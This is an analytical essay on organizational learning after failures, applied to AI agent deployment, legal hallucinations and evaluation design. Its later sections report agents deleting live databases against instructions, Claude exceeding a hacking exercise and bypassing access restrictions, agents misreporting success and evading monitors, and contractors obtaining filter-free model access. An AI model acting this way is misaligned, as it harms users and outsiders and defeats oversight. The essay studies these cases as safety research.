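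They tested the theory on 146 pharmaceutical companies that introduced drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the companies had a serious drug error in that period. An error meant withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to get a new drug approved, or having to add a prominent new warning to a label. After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. This caution declined over time.

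Staff turnover, new executives, reorganizations and investor pressure can all contribute to forgetting the lessons of a failure. Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* adds that early success in preventing a similar failure can give an organization a false sense of security.

Patents and clinical trials are indirect measures of attention. A company that has just lost an important drug may apply for fewer patents because it has less money, and it may run fewer trials later because the first ones answered its questions. Fading attention is a mistake when the danger is still there, and Haunschild and colleagues found that declining focus on safety led to further errors. But managers near a hurricane were right to let their extra cash run down again, since the danger had not grown.

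Liu and Triantis simulate this cycle in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*. In their model, attention to safety grows only when a serious error occurs and shrinks steadily the rest of the time. If it shrinks with a time constant of 12 months, an organization will have about 37 percent of its extra attention left after a year without errors and 14 percent after two. The model contains no new data, so it can't show how quickly real organizations forget. But it does illustrate how careful organizations learn less from failure because they have fewer errors. An AI company with excellent monitoring may go years without an incident, and its executives may then doubt that the monitoring is worth paying for.

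### Learning from failed launches

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) gives a more optimistic picture of how long lessons last. It found that organizations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that knowledge from failure faded more slowly. This is compatible with the drug study, because knowledge from failure could outlast knowledge from success and still fade.

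However, *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that a standard method in this field, which it says Madsen and Desai used, can indicate learning where there is none. The method tests whether an organization's chance of failing depends on how many successes and failures it has already had. The paper checked the method on random sequences of 1,000 events, each with a 1 percent chance of failure. Because that chance was fixed, past failures should have made no difference.

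The method goes wrong because of how the counts build up. After a third failure, for instance, the number of past failures stays at three while the number of past successes rises until a fourth failure occurs. That fourth failure is the only failure among the events with three past failures, and it has the most past successes. The same is true for every other number of past failures, so past successes seem to raise the risk of failure. The calculation offsets this by making past failures seem to lower the risk. In one random sequence, each past failure appeared to reduce the chance of another by about 3 percentage points, which is impossible when the chance is only 1 percent.

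The paper then used a different method on liver transplant data to test whether a failed operation affected the outcomes of the next few. It found little evidence of learning, and in some versions of the analysis a failure made another failure more likely. It did not reanalyse the rocket launches, so Madsen and Desai may still be right, but their result is weak support for the hope that an organization will learn a lasting lesson from a bad enough failure.

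What an organization blames for a failure may also affect how much it learns. *Driven to Distraction* argues that failures caused by human error take up much of an organization's limited attention. This is another reason to be careful about blaming the employee who approved an AI system's action.

### Close calls that make people feel safer

An organization can also become less careful while the warnings continue. In one experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley gave all participants the same data about failures but told only one group about near misses. That group took more risks. Dillon and Tinsley argue that people count a near miss as a success because nothing bad happened, when they should count it as a failure that luck prevented.

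When this happens repeatedly, it can lead to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. Her study of the *Challenger* accident describes how engineers and managers came to accept a fault they had first considered abnormal. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. Each time the shuttle came home safely, the damage seemed more like an acceptable risk. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and seven people died. Similarly, foam had broken off and hit the shuttle on many flights before a foam strike destroyed *Columbia*.

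The same thing could happen with an AI agent that sometimes uses a password nobody meant it to have. If it finishes its task and does no damage, its users may be pleased, and after 50 such tasks they may see this as how the agent normally works, even though each one showed that it could get into systems it should not be able to reach. Reminding staff of an old accident won't help much if they don't see the current behaviour as a warning. A better safeguard is to decide in advance which actions count as failures and record them even when they do no harm.

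### What happens to the list of repairs

After an incident, an organization usually makes a list of things to change. Pope and Sillito (2026) examined what happened to such lists at Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, which publishes its incident reports and software development records. They collected 477 reports from 2015 to 2024, containing 1,362 planned actions, and compared the resulting tasks with a random sample of Wikimedia's other tasks.

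About 30 percent of the planned actions had no link to a task or code change. Engineers may have carried out some of these without recording the link, but anyone checking later would have had trouble finding out. Of the 810 tracked tasks, engineers had completed 72.6 percent and abandoned 10.9 percent, and the rest were still open when the researchers collected their data in 2025. Engineers completed a smaller share of other tasks, 61.6 percent, mainly because they more often closed those as duplicates or invalid.

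But the repairs were slow. The median task took 68 days to close, compared with 29 for other work, and a quarter took more than 447 days. Apart from a small number of emergencies, which typically took 12 hours, giving a task a higher priority did not speed it up. Some delays had good reasons, such as further investigation. Others arose when engineers finished the most important part and left the rest, or forgot the task because it had no clear owner.

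Wikimedia followed through more than the research on forgetting might suggest, but it is a single, unusually open organization. Pope and Sillito stopped tracking changes once engineers added them to the code, so they can't say whether the changes prevented anything. Their data cover what engineers planned to add or alter, and don't show whether anyone later removed a safeguard that had become unnecessary.

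The long delays could also explain why some temporary limits last. If a company bans an AI agent until it has built a safer way to use it, and that work falls in the slowest quarter, the ban will last more than a year without anyone deciding it should.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Nine months later, another agent deleted PocketOS's database. The second accident does not necessarily show that nobody learned from the first, even though the first had been international news.

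According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had been building an app with Replit's agent for nine days and had told it to stop making changes. The agent deleted the data anyway, then told Lemkin that it could not be restored. That was wrong, Fortune (2025) reported, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand. PocketOS was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how the Cursor agent deleted the company's data in nine seconds with a single command to the hosting company Railway.

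| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction the agent ignored | Make no changes | Run no destructive commands |
| How it reached live data | Its development work had access to the live database | It found a key to the whole hosting account |
| How the data came back | The customer restored it | Railway restored it two days later |
| What the vendor changed | Replit separated development from live databases and added a mode for planning only | Railway delayed deletions for 48 hours, including those requested by programs |

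Replit's main repair, separating the test environment from the live one, would not have saved PocketOS, which already kept the two apart. The agent was working in the test environment when it found the key. Cursor and Railway also used different software from Replit's, so neither got the repair automatically.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the key could have been restricted. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete anything. He wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict such keys. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed but concedes that the company hadn't made the choice obvious. On either account, a customer had unknowingly stored a key far more powerful than the job required.

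The two accidents did share a broader lesson, that telling an agent not to delete data doesn't prevent it from doing so. Railway had already built a safeguard that didn't depend on the agent's obedience. In an earlier article, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab described a 48-hour period in which customers could undo the deletion of a storage volume. The sample code in that article deletes data immediately unless the request specifies a delay. The 48-hour period applied to deletions made on Railway's website but not to commands that programs sent to the older interface.

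Railway's correction was too narrow. The company had recognized the danger of accidental deletion and protected against it in one way of deleting data, but not in another that AI agents were increasingly likely to use. It could have found the gap without knowing anything about Replit, by listing every way to delete a customer's data.

Crane also accuses Cursor of ignoring warnings from its own users. He writes that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug after an agent deleted files despite being told not to run anything. Crane was angry and had contacted lawyers, so his account is not neutral. Still, an earlier failure of the same product is much better evidence of under-correction than a failure at Replit.

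Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" with too much access. Once he was in touch with Crane, Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. The recovery made the incident closer to a near miss than a disaster, although Crane's customers had already spent a Saturday without their bookings. Crane told Leib that he would still use AI every day, but that he had thought he was protected.

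### Invented court citations

Lawyers have had longer to learn from a famous failure. On June 22, 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, federal judge P. Kevin Castel in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by HEC Paris researcher Damien Charlotin, lists ten fabricated items in the case. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. In May 2025, when Charlotin's database held 116 cases, 20 of them from that month, Willison (2025) called his earlier hope naive.

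The total had reached 712 by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On October 10, 2026, it was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States. Vaquill, which sells legal data, counted the US cases involving lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 so far. Most of the other US cases involved people representing themselves, who may never have heard of *Mata*.

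Courts have responded mainly by punishing the lawyers they caught.

| Date | Court | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Colorado's disciplinary judge | Suspended a lawyer who had blamed an intern; he served 90 days |
| December 2025 | Federal court in Oregon (*Couvrette*) | Found a cover-up; the case later cost about $110,000, the largest US sum for a case involving a lawyer |
| February 2026 | Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court | Imposed $2,500, and said that more candor would probably have reduced it |
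| May 2026 | Florida Supreme Court | Required filings to verify that the cited authorities exist |
| June 2026 | Ninth Circuit, another appeals court | Fined lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them for six months and made their firm certify its filings for two years |

Some judges set general rules early. In May 2023, while *Mata* was still undecided, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. But courts have adopted such rules unevenly. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule for all its cases but rejected it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida's rule came almost three years after *Mata*.

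Some lawyers also seem to have learned too narrow a lesson from *Mata*. A lawyer who concludes that ChatGPT invents cases may switch to a product made for lawyers and stop checking. In an April 2026 case before the Sixth Circuit, counsel admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw. UNC Law Library cites a study in which specialized legal research tools gave false information 17 to 33 percent of the time. Most entries in Charlotin's database don't identify the tool, but Vaquill counted roughly 30 to 40 US cases involving lawyers that name a product sold to the legal profession.

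### What a growing count can show

The number of cases involving US lawyers rose almost fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. Lawyers also used AI more, so the increase does not prove that they became more careless. Suppose they made 1 million AI-assisted filings in 2024, which would mean 14 cases per million. The rate would have fallen to about 10 per million if they made 20 million such filings in 2025, but almost tripled, to about 41, if they made 5 million.

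Nobody knows the real number of filings. Surveys provide some hints. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites one in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. But a count of users doesn't show how much each person uses AI. Someone who tried it once in 2024 and now uses it for every brief counts as one user in both years.

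The number of cases is also an incomplete measure of the errors. Charlotin includes only decisions in which a court discussed the problem, and some of those ended in a warning. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, so they may catch a larger share of invented citations than they did in 2023. Counts also differ by source. At the start of June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 US cases, while UNC Law Library found 889 on the research service Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. In Britain, a tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 cases in October 2026, but that total combines suspected and confirmed cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

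Courts could estimate how often filings cite invented cases by checking every citation in a random sample. If they checked 10,000 filings and found no invented cases, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of all filings contained one. They would not need to know which lawyers had used AI or wait for someone to complain.

For agents that can delete databases, even the number of accidents is uncertain, because a company that quietly restores its data has no reason to tell anyone. One widely reported accident in July 2025 and another in April 2026 are compatible with an accident rate that rose, fell or stayed the same. If agents performed ten times as many tasks with access to live data in the later period, the same number of accidents would mean a tenth of the risk per task.

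Even when the failure rate is falling, a response can be inadequate if an easy precaution would prevent most of the remaining failures. That seems true of invented citations, since anyone can look up a case before citing it. Fines may be too small to make lawyers check. Suppose checking a brief takes an hour of a lawyer's time, worth $300. Vaquill found a median payment of $3,000 in US cases where a lawyer had to pay. Ignoring harm to the client and to the lawyer's reputation, checking would save the lawyer money only if more than one unchecked brief in ten led to such a payment.

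Automatic checks would cost much less. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit for which Hicks writes, offers free tools for comparing citations with court records. A court could run a similar check on each brief at filing and return any brief with a citation that doesn't match a real case. This would catch invented cases but not real cases that a lawyer has misdescribed.

An early correction by the legal databases suggests that this kind of safeguard can last. Castel had attached one of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his decision as an example. Westlaw and Lexis at first added its full text, with links to other invented cases. Within days, both replaced the text with an image, so users could read it but not search it or click its links. Both have since made mistakes with other fake citations, sometimes linking one to a real case with the same reference number. But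 according to UNC Law Library, only one other court has cited *Varghese* in three years, and it did so to warn lawyers about invented cases.

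## What a retreat does to the collection of safety data

Nobody can tell whether lawyers' AI-assisted filings have become more reliable, because nobody counts them. A company that restricts its own AI agent can count the agent's tasks, but there will be fewer of them. If the agent does a twentieth of the work it did before, the company needs about twenty times as long to learn how often the agent fails. The remaining tasks may also be quite different from the ones that went wrong.

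### Why a bad start is hard to correct

Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the hot stove effect after this mistake. They argued that an organization can look afraid of risk or resistant to change merely because it sensibly repeats what has worked and drops what hasn't.

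An organization's first results with a new system depend partly on luck. If they make the system look better than it is, the organization keeps using it, and later results lower its opinion. If they make the system look worse than it is, the organization stops using it and gets no later results to correct its opinion. Overestimates therefore get corrected more often than underestimates.

Suppose an AI agent succeeds on 95 percent of tasks, and a company gains 1 point from each success and loses 10 points from each failure. The company gains 0.45 points per task on average, so the agent is worth using. Suppose also that many companies each try the agent on ten tasks and give it up if their total is negative. One failure is enough to make the total negative, because nine successes and one failure add up to −1. The chance of at least one failure in ten tasks is about 40 percent, so about 40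 percent of the companies abandon a useful agent. Most of them saw exactly one failure and believe that the agent loses them 0.1 points per task. They won't get new results that could correct this estimate unless they try the agent again.

Suppose a worse agent fails on 15 percent of tasks and loses 0.65 points per task on average. About 20 percent of companies see no failure in ten tasks and keep it. But these companies will probably discover their mistake, because they can expect to lose about 65 points over the next 100 tasks.

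A longer trial protects the useful agent, but it costs more when the agent is bad.

| Tasks before deciding | Chance of dropping the useful agent | Average loss on the bad agent during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 20 | 26% | 13 points |
| 100 | 3% | 65 points |

Denrell and March argue more generally that organizations which learn slowly or remember imprecisely are less likely to reject something good after a few bad results, but more likely to persist with something bad.

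Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* proves that the bias remains even when people reduce their use of the option they think is worse instead of avoiding it. This applies to most companies that cut back an AI system, because they still use it for something. For example, one company might overrate an agent and give it 1,000 tasks a month, while another underrates it by the same amount and gives it 50. The second company needs 20 months to collect as much evidence as the first collects in one.

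Denrell also shows that most learners who update their beliefs correctly, by Bayes' rule, end up underestimating an option's value. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a handbook chapter, explains why even a rational algorithm can have this bias. Stopping can be right when the losses from another hundred trials would probably exceed the value of the information. A company that gives up a useful agent may therefore have decided reasonably while underestimating the agent.

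People can also learn to avoid a broader category than they need to. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, had 101 people play beekeepers who decided which hives to harvest. The bees varied in four features, such as stripes and wings, and were dangerous only if they had a particular combination of two. Harvesting a friendly hive earned 2 cents, and harvesting a dangerous one cost 10. Some players learned whether a hive was dangerous only if they harvested it, while others also learned this about the hives they avoided.

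In a later test, the players who had learned only from their own harvests made the right choice 71.5 percent of the time, against 81.5 percent for the others. More of them had settled on a rule based on one feature, so they also avoided harmless bees that had it. They thought 35.8 percent of hives were dangerous, while the other group thought 28.2 percent were, and the true figure was 25 percent. (The difference between the two groups' estimates narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.)

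A company could fall into the same trap if its agent pays the wrong account only when a supplier announces new bank details by email. If the company stops letting the agent make any payments to changed accounts, it will never learn that the agent correctly handles changes announced through the company's supplier website.

Rich and Gureckis also simulated a learner that received feedback just as often, but on hives chosen at random, and it did not develop the bias. The choice of tasks a company observes can therefore matter as much as the number of tasks.

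This evidence is better for showing that the trap exists than for estimating its size. The two groups of players did not earn significantly different amounts, and Rich and Gureckis note that researchers have found the original hot stove effect surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. Measuring the trap among organizations that have dropped an AI agent would be even harder, because someone would have to keep testing an agent the organization no longer wants.

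### When early users see no failure

Rare but very damaging failures cause the opposite error. Suppose an agent gains 1 point on 99.9 percent of tasks but loses 2,000 points on the rest, for example by deleting a database. It loses about 1 point per task on average, so it isn't worth using. About 90 percent of companies that try it on 100 tasks see no failure and conclude that it gains 1 point every time. Even after 1,000 tasks, 37 percent still have not seen a failure.

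These companies will keep using the agent, so most of them will eventually discover this kind of failure by losing a database. A good early record is weak evidence about such failures. A company deciding whether to lift a limit needs to know how many successful tasks would be enough to justify lifting it.

### How many tasks it takes to show that failures are rare

If a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it completes *n* tasks in a row without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* tasks without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a system fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, a company needs about 300,000 tasks without a failure.

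| Tasks per month | Time to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 | What six months without a failure can show |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 months | Below 1 in 200,000 |
| 5,000 | 60 months | Below 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 tasks, or almost eight years at 5,000 a month. The rule also assumes that the system and its tasks stay the same, but developers replace their models every few months. A company that cuts an agent's work to 5,000 tasks a month will therefore probably never show that the agent fails less than once in 100,000 tasks. Twenty companies in that position could show this in three months by pooling their records, provided they use the same model in similar ways.

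A long pause may also make a company worse at judging the next system. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models an organization that learns how to evaluate new opportunities from those it has already accepted. Each rejection resets its knowledge to a baseline. Under many but not all conditions, this makes an organization that has accepted several opportunities in a row more likely to accept another. A company that skipped the third version of an agent would have less to compare the fourth with than a company that had used all three. Real organizations probably keep more of their knowledge than the one in the model.

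Estimating the rate of a common failure takes far less data than estimating the rate of a rare one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Those 43 runs are enough to estimate that the rate in that exercise was probably between 1 in 10 and 1 in 3. A retreat mainly makes it harder to learn about rare failures, which are often the ones that led to it.

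### How far a car has to drive

Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, did this kind of calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. According to Fortune (2016), Americans drove about 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,028 people died in crashes, or about one death per 94 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 280 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

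Injuries are much more common, at about one per 1.3 million miles, so 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. But Susan Paddock, who co-wrote the study, said even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. A car as safe as a human driver would injure seven or eight people in 10 million miles. Once injuries occur, telling a slightly safer car from an average driver takes far more miles than the rule of three gives.

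Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating the reliability of self-driving cars would take at least hundreds of millions of miles on the road, and for some comparisons hundreds of billions. The fleets of the time would have taken decades or centuries to drive that far, so test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before the public used them.

Ten years later, Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. Waymo did this much faster than the old fleets could have because it opened and expanded a commercial service. Much of the evidence for letting the cars carry passengers therefore came from the service itself.

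A second RAND study, Kalra and Groves' *The Enemy of Good* (2017), estimated how delaying self-driving cars would affect road deaths. It compared letting the cars onto the market when they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Kalra and Groves simulated many possible futures, with different assumptions about how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all of these futures in the short term and in all of them in the long term, and in some the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives.

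Most of that benefit depends on the cars continuing to improve after their introduction and on people continuing to adopt them. Cars that are 10 percent safer would prevent only about 320 deaths a year at 2013 rates if they did a tenth of all US driving. The benefit would shrink if early crashes frightened people away or led to long bans.

The two studies are also hard to apply together. A regulator that wants to admit cars once they are 10 percent safer would need, by a rough calculation, more than 20 billion miles of driving to confirm such a small improvement in deaths. In practice, it would have to decide on weaker evidence, such as injuries, minor crashes and simulations.

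The argument for using AI agents early is weaker if nobody studies their failures. A car company that records every mile can find and repair a fault, but a company that doesn't notice its agent's bad emails may learn nothing from a million of them. The argument is also based on total harm, regardless of who suffers it, and the people an agent emails have not accepted the risk of its mistakes, though its customers may have.

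### Which tasks remain in the record

After an incident, managers usually keep delegating the tasks they consider safe. Suppose again that nearly all of the invoice agent's errors occur in the 2 percent of payments that go to new accounts, where it fails about once in 200. If the company stops letting it pay new accounts, its failure rate drops almost to zero even though the agent hasn't improved. A year of perfect payments to familiar accounts then gives the company no evidence about whether the agent could now handle new ones.

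Approval steps also hide failures. If a clerk corrects an account number before the money moves, and the software saves only the final payment, the record will show a success. It is also a mistake to treat each approval as proof that the agent was right, because people who approve hundreds of requests miss most of the dangerous ones. To learn from an approval step, a company has to save what the agent proposed, what the reviewer decided and the outcome.

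When an organization bans AI, employees can keep using it without leaving a record. In 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 57 percent said they had hidden their use of it. Given these answers, it would be unwise to assume that employees stop using AI when their company forbids it. The survey doesn't show that bans cause secret use, however, since many of the employers had no ban and some had no clear policy.

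Unapproved use can escape notice even at a company that develops AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The case shows only how long unapproved use can go unseen, because the contractors were not getting around a ban imposed after an incident.

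Suppose a ban cuts staff use of a chatbot by 80 percent and moves the rest to personal accounts. There are fewer chances for a leak, so the ban may have made the company safer. But the company can no longer see any of the remaining use. If confidential data leaks, the company has no logs to check and doesn't know how many conversations took place before the leak.

### Whether people report what went wrong

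Records of harmless failures depend heavily on people's willingness to report them, and punishment gives people a reason not to. To encourage reporting in US aviation, NASA has run a confidential system since 1976 for pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it removes names from their reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, generally doesn't fine or suspend someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a person who has committed another violation within the past five years can lose it.

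NASA receives the reports but has no power to punish anyone, which probably makes the promise easier to believe. An AI company could copy this by sending reports to a safety team that has no say in staff evaluations.

In 2001 Denmark passed a law that gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported incidents. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection alone can't explain the increase, but it is very unlikely that flying in Denmark had become 65 times more dangerous. An AI company that starts protecting staff who report failures should expect a similar rise in reports, and its managers should decide in advance not to treat that rise as a reason to put more limits on its AI.

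Protected reporting works only if concealment like Cruise's remains punishable, because an organization that can hide failures without penalty has no need for a protected way to report them.

Laws on AI incidents are newer and cover much less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term mainly covers events that kill or injure people or involve a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.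 The state keeps the reports out of public records but will publish anonymized summaries from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice for these developers suggests deadlines for the first report, including 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. The Act's separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, do not apply yet.

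Few of the most instructive incidents would clearly meet these definitions. The false police tip in Philadelphia injured no one. PocketOS lost its database for two days, but the California law applies to the developers of advanced models, not the many companies that use them. Neither law requires companies to report how many tasks their systems performed, so if reports double from one year to the next, officials can't tell whether the systems have become less safe. California does require self-driving car companies to report certain harmless incidents and the miles their cars travel.

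### When an incident produces more data

Some incidents have increased what an organization knows, although retreats have so far seemed to reduce it. What an organization learns depends on how many tasks its AI performs and how many of those someone reviews. Suppose a company runs 100,000 tasks a month and reviews 1 percent of them. If it responds to an incident by halving the number of tasks and reviewing all that remain, it goes from 1,000 reviewed tasks a month to 50,000.

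Breaches in the summer of 2026 led Anthropic to search hundreds of millions of old transcripts while some of its training was paused. Anthropic also signed an agreement giving METR, an independent evaluation organization, access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. It published the full transcript of its most worrying incident so that other researchers could study it, and added tests for the behavior to the checks it runs before each release. Anthropic had most of the raw data before July but had not looked at it closely.

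Records of ordinary use can be just as informative, even when no incident has occurred. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. About 2 percent contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2 percent contained a severe case of an agent evading its monitors. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and reported that it had converted the tests. Zhang could measure these rates only because people had used the agents for real work and kept the records.

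Searching old records has limits, though. If a company has run only 50,000 tasks, its records probably contain no example of a failure that occurs once in a million. People also tend to search for whatever has just gone wrong. And once a company has reviewed its old transcripts, it needs new ones, which accumulate slowly during a long retreat.

### Testing without the live web

Anthropic's decision in October 2026 to cut live internet access from its internal evaluations involves a difficult trade-off between safety and realism. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the actions that led to the decision into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits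 on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than that summer's break-ins.

In a closed environment, none of these actions could have affected an outside organization, but Anthropic might not have discovered them either. Someone building a copy of part of the web for a test would probably not think to include link shorteners or a poorly protected paid database. Anthropic admitted a similar gap in its earlier assessment. Its tests before release had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope, which is the situation Claude faced in the summer's incidents.

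The cut also affects the area where Anthropic has the most to learn. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that the company said its alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer. The measure covers internal evaluations but not released products, so customers could use a model on the live web that Anthropic had evaluated only offline.

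A closed test can also be misleading because models often recognize that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, examines the figures Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts, internal signs suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. As the post points out, Anthropic didn't estimate how much this changed the model's behavior, or whether it made the model act better or worse.

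In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six made the right decision less often in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, although many people would guess that a model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference, and a false purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from the true one.

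If this holds elsewhere, a company that retreats into closed tests may get results that are too pessimistic and keep its limits longer than it should. But other tests could be too optimistic. When Anthropic recreated one of the summer's incidents, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the results don't show what they would do if they believed it was real.

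AISI faced the same choice. Its hacking tests used to include internet access as standard, but they no longer do. The access made the tests more realistic, but nine runs affected outsiders, which is a serious drawback.

Anthropic's limit on live web access seems justified while its monitoring remains unproven, since nobody noticed the police tip for two months. Anthropic can also test much of that monitoring offline, for example by planting forbidden actions in a closed environment and counting how many the monitors catch. If the models first had to show that they behave well on the live web, the limit could never end, because it prevents them from showing this. The drawbacks of the limit will grow with each new model that Anthropic has to judge without live tests.

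### Learning while the limits are in force

An organization that has taken work away from an agent can still learn about it in several ways.

| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The agent proposes an action on each real task, while a person does the work without seeing the proposal | What would have happened after the agent's first step |
| Simulation | The agent works on recorded or invented tasks in a closed environment | Situations the designers did not imagine, and how the agent acts when it believes the task is real |
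| Staged trial | The agent does a small share of real tasks, with a cap on possible losses | Rare failures |

Shadow running suits the invoice agent because each payment is a single decision that the company can compare with the clerk's. At 1,000 payments a day, the company could collect 300,000 proposals in 300 days, as many as if the agent had stayed in charge. When the agent and the clerk disagree, someone has to find out which was wrong.

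The method works less well for an agent that takes fifty steps to repair a program, because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Supervised driving has a similar weakness, since nobody sees what the car would have done next once the driver takes over. Engineers can estimate it by rerunning the moment in a simulator.

Shadow running is also expensive because a person still does all the work, so the company gives up $5,000 a day in savings. However, the test can take 12 days rather than 300. The company can accept at most one failure in 4,000 payments, and showing that the agent fails less often than that takes 12,000 payments without a failure. Those 12 days mean $60,000 in lost savings, and the test takes about 19 days if the agent makes one mistake. A company should work out what failure rate it can accept before it decides how much evidence to demand.

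Simulation is much cheaper per task and can safely include disasters, such as an agent finding a key to the main database. It is best for checking whether a known fault has been fixed, because a company can run the agent through the same situation thousands of times before and after the repair. But Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a claim that a model is safe is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. A million simulated payments will not reveal a type of fraud that the designers left out.

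A staged trial includes real suppliers, real fraud and the consequences of the agent's actions. If the company gives the agent 1 percent of payments, or 10 a day, the agent will have handled 300 after a month. If there are no failures, that shows a failure rate below 1 in 100, which is enough to rule out a gross fault and perhaps to raise the agent's share. At that pace, showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 82 years, so a staged trial has to expand to provide much evidence about rare failures.

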